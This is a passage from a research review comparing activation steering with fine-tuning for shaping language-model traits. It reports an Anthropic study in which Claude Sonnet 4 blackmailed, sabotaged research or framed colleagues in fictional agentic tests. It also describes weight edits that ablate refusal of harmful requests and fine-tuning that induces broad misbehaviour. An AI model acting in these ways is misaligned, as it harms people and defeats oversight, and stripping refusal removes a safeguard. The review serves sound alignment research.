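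Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, tested plain difference-in-means vectors on 18 multiple-choice tasks, which makes it easier to see where steering stops working. Their method builds the contrast pairs from the model's own mistakes. If the model answers that the capital of France is London, one version of the method uses the question with "Paris" as the positive example and the same question with "London" as the negative one. The steering vector is the difference between the model's activations on the two examples, averaged over all its mistakes on the training questions. They chose the layer and strength on separate questions and tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

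| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Effect of steering on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 10 | +10.1 points |
| Moral judgement | 3 | +5.2 points |
| Truthfulness and sycophancy | 2 | +34.8 points |
| Science questions and law-school admission tests | 3 | no consistent gain |

Cui and Chen conclude that steering changes behaviour but does not improve intelligence. However, steering improved performance on all three tasks in the last row in a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The gains in the other two models were negligible or inconsistent.

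The result could reflect the difference between eliciting knowledge the model already has and teaching it something new, but it could also reflect whether all the questions need a similar change. The right answer to the bias questions is often that the text doesn't say, for example when someone asks which of two visitors to a lawyer's office understood the discussion. A general push towards caution would help with many such questions at once. No single push helps with both a question about magnetism and one about digestion, even if the model already has the knowledge to answer both.

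Bas and Novak's results support this alternative. Their model could play Marie Curie well when prompted to, so it knew enough about her, but steering did much worse. Steering can fail to bring out knowledge the model has, so its failure on a task isn't evidence that the model would have to learn something new.

Cui and Chen also didn't fine-tune a model on the science and law questions. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples might not have taught it much either, so the last row shows a limit of their vectors, not an advantage of training. Adila and colleagues got better results on science and maths by training vectors of the same fixed form, which suggests that the limit comes partly from how Cui and Chen built theirs.

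In the only comparison with fine-tuning in *Painless Activation Steering*, steering raised the accuracy of Vicuna 7B, an older chat model, on TruthfulQA by 22%, while SFT raised it by 9%. But Cui and Chen searched for the best layer and strength for their own method, whereas the fine-tuned model had been trained and published by other people. The steering vectors for truthfulness and sycophancy also lowered accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, by an average of 13 and 21 points respectively, mainly because the search had chosen very high strengths.

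A steering vector can even reproduce some of the effects that training has in new situations. Cao and colleagues used one to reproduce the broad misbehaviour of a model fine-tuned on insecure code. The model was fine-tuned with LoRA, whose effect can vary with the input, but adding the same vector for every input reproduced much of the misbehaviour beyond code.

### Training generalises unevenly too

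Steering vectors are unreliable on some prompts, but this favours training only if trained behaviour is more dependable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed evidence on this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful behaviour by Claude Sonnet 4 when it acted on its own in fictional scenarios. In 22% of test cases, the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a colleague to reach its goal.

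Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. The rate fell only to 15%. They then rewrote the training answers so that the assistant also explained its values and reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a very different dataset with only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of near-copies of the test. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but never has to act. The model trained on it also behaved better in a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies improved behaviour on the test but did not reduce misalignment in the audit. The researchers consider such training risky because it removes the visible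 misbehaviour but leaves much of the underlying problem.

So training a model on chat advice can also change how it behaves when it uses tools on its own, which supports the stronger claim. But this depends heavily on the examples. In the advice dataset, leaving out one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%. This increase came from changing only the data, and it is larger than many of the gaps between steering and fine-tuning in other experiments.

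Other developers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before it learns to reason and follow instructions. Documents about badly behaved systems made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training. On more realistic chats and agent tasks, the choice between the two kinds of document made no substantial difference. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents and stories lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and different documents, so it isn't clear which explains the different results.

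Anthropic has also had mixed results more recently. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it comes from people who have access to the models and strongly want the training to work.

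These results mean that an engineer can't assume a trained trait will carry over just because it is in the weights. They don't show that steering would have done better, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tested it on the same problems.

### What a fair test would hold equal

The experiments disagree partly because they give steering and fine-tuning different advantages. A fair test would first give both the same kinds of data. Steering methods usually learn from both good and bad examples, whereas SFT learns only from good ones, as in AxBench. DPO can use both, so it would often be a fairer comparison. Hsu and colleagues came closer than most to a fair test by giving all their methods the same rank and letting them act on every token, but their steering directions came from labelled prompts that the fine-tuned models never saw.

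Tuning effort matters as much. Wu and colleagues searched for the best steering strength for each concept, and Cui and Chen compared a tuned vector with a fine-tuned model they had downloaded. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of trial runs, including runs to choose LoRA's learning rate and how strongly to apply its weight changes after training. It would also include a steering vector trained with the same loss as the fine-tuned model. Otherwise, fine-tuning might do better only because gradient descent works better than averaging.

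The choice of trait can decide the result in advance. A cheerful tone suits a fixed vector, while a stranger's face or a new language suits training. A test of eliciting against teaching needs at least three kinds of target:

- behaviour the model shows when a prompt asks for it, and that needs a similar change on every input, such as a formal tone
- behaviour the model also shows when asked, but that needs a different change on each input, such as playing a historical figure
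- behaviour no prompt can produce, such as answering questions about a person invented for the experiment

If steering did worse than fine-tuning only on the invented person, that would support the distinction between eliciting and teaching. If it also did worse on the historical figure, the gap would have more to do with how much the change has to vary.

Finally, researchers should test both methods on the same new situations, chosen before any tuning. The step from giving advice to acting alone, as in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, is a good example because the two situations share a principle and little else. Researchers should also compare the methods at the same loss of general ability, since a stronger vector or a longer training run can always push a trait further while making the model somewhat less capable overall.

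## The view that steering and training work best together

An engineer can use both steering and fine-tuning, although tests that compare them treat them as alternatives. Ostermann and colleagues describe steering as a separate kind of adaptation. If steering and training serve different purposes, combining them could achieve more than either does alone.

### What each can express

Adila and colleagues show that small weight changes and small activation changes have nearly the same effect, but they also prove that this similarity has limits. A skip connection carries an MLP's input x past the MLP unchanged and adds it to the output F(x), so the layer passes on x + F(x). Fine-tuning the MLP's output matrix can rescale F(x) without changing x. An adapter that steers after the block receives only the sum, so it changes x and F(x) together.

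The example uses a single number x and sets F(x) to max(0, x), a common nonlinear function called ReLU. Fine-tuning can produce x + αF(x), and steering can produce β(x + F(x)). Suppose the task is to return the absolute value of x.

| | x = 2 | x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 1 |
| Original layer | 4 | −1 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 + 2α | −1 |
| Steering | 4β | −β |
| Both | β(2 + 2α) | −β |

Fine-tuning alone can't correct the second column, because F(x) is zero there. Steering alone also fails, because the first column needs β = 0.5 and the second needs β = −1. Combining fine-tuning and steering solves the task, with α = −2 and β = −1.

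The example makes fine-tuning look weaker than it usually is. If the MLP also computed max(0, −x), fine-tuning alone could solve the task, and a real MLP computes thousands of such functions. Fine-tuning usually changes attention too. Steering is also less limited in practice, because x and F(x) often point in different directions, so an adapter can treat them differently. "Steering" here means a trained adapter that multiplies the activation, whereas a CAA vector only adds a constant, so the proof has little bearing on ordinary steering vectors.

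*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* analyses rank-one LoRA changes in a simplified form of attention. Such a change to the matrices that write information into the residual stream always shifts activations along one fixed direction, as a steering vector does. A change to the query and key matrices, which determine what the model attends to, shifts activations in directions that depend on the context. A fixed vector should therefore be a poor substitute for training that works mainly by changing what the model attends to.

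### Training both at once

Adila and colleagues tested the combination by training LoRA and an adapter together. Without further precautions, the two learned much the same thing, because both were trained on the same error. For example, if a layer's output is off by (3,0), gradient descent trains both to shift the output along (1,0), so the second adds little.

Their remedy is to stop the adapter from writing along any direction that LoRA writes to. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span LoRA's output directions, and W₂ is the adapter's output matrix, they replace W₂ with

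(I − VVᵀ)W₂

This would rule out the solution above, where both changes act on the same number. But with a second dimension, fine-tuning can write a copy of F(x) there, which the adapter can use to correct the first number. At x = 2, the layer then passes on (4, 2). The adapter adds −2 times the first number and 3 times the second to the first, giving 4 − 8 + 6 = 2. The same rule gives 1 at x = −1.

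The next table shows their accuracy, averaged over three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and three tasks (school maths, yes/no questions and common sense).

| Method | Parameters trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 60.9 |
| Adapter | 0.34% | 59.3 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.45% | 60.6 |
| Both, without the constraint | 0.79% | 60.7 |
| Both, with the constraint | 0.79% | 61.4 |
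| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.90% | 61.8 |

The constraint helps, but the paper's claim that joint training beats either method alone by up to 3.8% overstates the gain. That figure matches the gap between joint training (88.5) and rank-8 LoRA (84.7) on yes/no questions in Llama 3.2 1B. The adapter alone scored 86.2 on that test, so joint training beat its better component by 2.3 points. In three of the nine combinations of model and task, joint training did worse than its better component.

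A larger LoRA with a similar number of parameters did slightly better on average. Its lead comes from one result, common sense in Llama 3.2 1B, without which the two are about equal. These experiments measure accuracy on one task at a time and don't involve traits.

### Steering a fine-tuned model

The simplest way to combine the two is to fine-tune a model and then steer it. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using MAT-STEER to target truthfulness, toxicity and bias together. This is the clearest test of the combination on several wanted traits at once.

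| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
| MAT-STEER | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |
| SFT | 54.02 | 55.51 | 57.29 |
| SFT and MAT-STEER | 61.50 | 62.83 | 64.41 |
| DPO | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 |
| DPO and MAT-STEER | 63.53 | 63.09 | 64.57 |

Steering added about 7 points to each score of the fine-tuned models. Compared with steering alone, fine-tuning before steering added 4 to 5.5 points on toxicity and bias but made little difference to truthfulness, where SFT lowered the score slightly.

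On toxicity, SFT alone gained 7.4 points over the original model, steering alone gained 9.5, and the two together gained 14.7. SFT and steering must therefore have corrected largely different errors. Two training runs on different objectives might also complement each other, so this result doesn't require steering and SFT to express different functions. The fine-tuning was also light, and steering might add less to a more thoroughly trained model.

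*First-Order Steering* (2026) uses fine-tuning differently, training a separate LoRA adapter for each behaviour, merging the adapters and converting the result into steering vectors. Its merging method produced better steering than adding the adapters' weight changes. An engineer could use this approach to get vectors for several behaviours from training instead of from averages.

### Steering during training to keep a trait out

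Fine-tuning data can teach a useful skill along with an unwanted trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes preventative steering, which adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait throughout training and removes it afterwards. The idea is that if the vector supplies the trait, the weights don't have to learn it.

Suppose the training answers require a value of 5 along the trait direction and the model produces 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to add 4. If a steering vector adds the 4 during training instead, the weights don't need to change to produce the trait. If the vector adds 6, training has to push the model's own value down to −1, and it stays there after the vector is removed.

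Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on openly malicious answers. They added a difference-in-means vector for "evil" at layer 20 during training, then had a language model score the finished model's answers from 0 to 100.

| Vector strength during training | "Evil" score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
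| 9 | 2.8 |

A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the vector's direction matters. At a strength of 2, the finished model's activations lay further from the "evil" direction than the original model's had, as in the example where the vector adds 6. The method could also remove a trait the model already had. Earlier fine-tuning had brought one model to a score of 34.3. Grant and colleagues trained it further on similar data with the vector, and its score fell to 2.1.

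But the protection isn't very selective. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, so the same data taught a harmless trait and a harmful one. Without steering, the model learned both, writing 99.4% of its text in capitals and scoring 91.9 for evil. With the vector at strength 2, capitals fell to 50.8% and evil to 37.5. Strengths of 3 or more almost eliminated the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

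In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in nine setups, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait in the same data, such as answering in French while giving harmful advice, or writing in capitals while producing hate speech. Preventative steering was among the best of the four existing methods they tried. Their own method replaces the vector with a LoRA adapter. They train the adapter to show the unwanted trait, freeze it during the main training, and then discard it. A version with learned gates kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result suggests that a weight change can stand in for a trait better than a fixed vector can.

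How well preventative steering works also depends on the trait. Grant and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found the same weakness in three models. Fine-tuning without steering left trait scores of 89% to 100%. At the highest steering strength they tried, hallucination was still 70% to 95%, while sycophancy ranged from 28% to 76%.

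Tang and colleagues also measured safety, which earlier tests of preventative steering had left out. Steering against hallucination changed refusal more than it changed hallucination. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of harmful requests the model complied with on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Steering was probably in part restoring refusal that training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened, since the share was only 20% when the same model was trained on sycophancy data.

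Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Qwen 2.5 14B, compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, stayed level on another and fell on a third. Accuracy on academic questions barely changed, so a test of general ability would not have shown these changes. Each result comes from one training run, which makes the small shifts hard to interpret.

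All three papers add one vector at a time. An engineer might add two vectors to keep out two traits, but these could cancel each other during training, as they do when the model writes. One vector may sometimes protect against both traits. In the experiments by Grant and colleagues, the "evil" vector at strength 5 also reduced learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2. The sycophancy vector gave much less protection against "evil", leaving that score at 81.4.

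### Steering vectors as a training signal

A vector can also help a model learn what the engineer does want. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) apply this to SFT, where the example answers often differ in style from what the model would write. For each question, they subtract the model's activation on its own answer from its activation on the example answer. During training, they turn the activations at a middle layer a tenth of the way towards this difference. They use no vector when testing the model.

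The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Training with vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, school maths | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school maths | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, competition maths | 42.5 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, competition maths, learning from a larger model | 18.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, code | 46.1 | 46.5 |

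The largest gain started from a weak baseline. The larger model, which served as the teacher, wrote long chains of reasoning that the small model imitated poorly. Ordinary training with a different teacher that didn't write such chains reached 41.6%, so choosing a better teacher helped more than the vectors did. Llama 3.2 3B gained almost nothing at the default layer, although other layers worked better.

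Adding the vector again after training made the model worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the vector supplies the style and format of the example answers during training, so the weights can learn what makes an answer correct. In support of this, they found that training with the vector changed the model's activations in a direction almost perpendicular to it. Preventative steering works similarly: the vector supplies the unwanted trait during training, so the weights don't have to learn it.

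Chen and colleagues also use vectors in reinforcement learning, without adding them to the activations. The training method has the model write eight answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average. If all eight are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. The researchers therefore compute the average difference between correct and wrong answers and measure how far each wrong answer points in that direction. When all eight are wrong, an answer one standard deviation above the group's average on this measure gets a reward of 0.1 instead of 0, and an answer one standard deviation below gets −0.1.

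This raised Llama 3.2 3B from 81.8% to 84.5% on school maths, but Qwen3 4B only from 90.8% to 91.0%. On code, one model improved, one stayed the same and one got worse. These results come from single runs. Like the SFT results, they measure the accuracy of answers, not traits.

### Whether a steered behaviour survives later training

People often fine-tune a model after someone else has released it, so a provider who builds steering into a model needs to know whether the effect will last. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For a unit direction d, they changed the matrices that write to the residual stream to

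W' = W − a·ddᵀW

With a = 1, these matrices add nothing along d, which has the same effect as directional ablation. A smaller value of a weakens the direction, and changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens it. They used the minus sign to remove refusal and the plus sign to make answers shorter, but in separate copies of each model, so no copy was steered on both traits.

They then trained all the weights further, using either SFT on a general set of instructions or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table shows averages over the five models.

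| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| After steering | 6% | 60.7 |
| After steering and SFT | 61% | 68.6 |
| After steering and RLHF | 7% | 59.4 |

SFT brought back most of the refusals, yet no training run reversed more than 0.79% of the edit to the weights. This is possible because the edit blocks only one route to refusal. Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the sum of two numbers exceeds 3, and the edit stops the model from writing to the first number. Fine-tuning can make the model refuse again by raising the second number to 4. The first number stays at zero, so the edit is intact but no longer prevents refusal. A provider who checked only the weights would wrongly conclude that the steering still worked.

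Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two traits to the training data. About 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals, which directly opposed the edit, while few examples opposed short answers. This explanation fits the averages but not every model, since SFT also completely reversed the effect on length in SOLAR 10.7B. The experiment didn't test the explanation directly by varying the share of refusals in the data. It also can't show that RLHF disturbs the edits less than SFT does, because the two used different data and settings.

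Glass and colleagues didn't identify how the fine-tuned models now produce refusals, or try steering them again along the old direction. They expect steering them again would fail, since the recovered behaviour probably no longer depends on that direction. They also didn't test LoRA, which is more common than training all the weights, or compare steered behaviour with trained behaviour. A model fine-tuned to be brief might lose its brevity just as easily, so the results don't show that steering is less durable than training. Glass and colleagues recommend steering while the model writes instead, where possible, because an engineer can compute a new vector after each round of fine-tuning.
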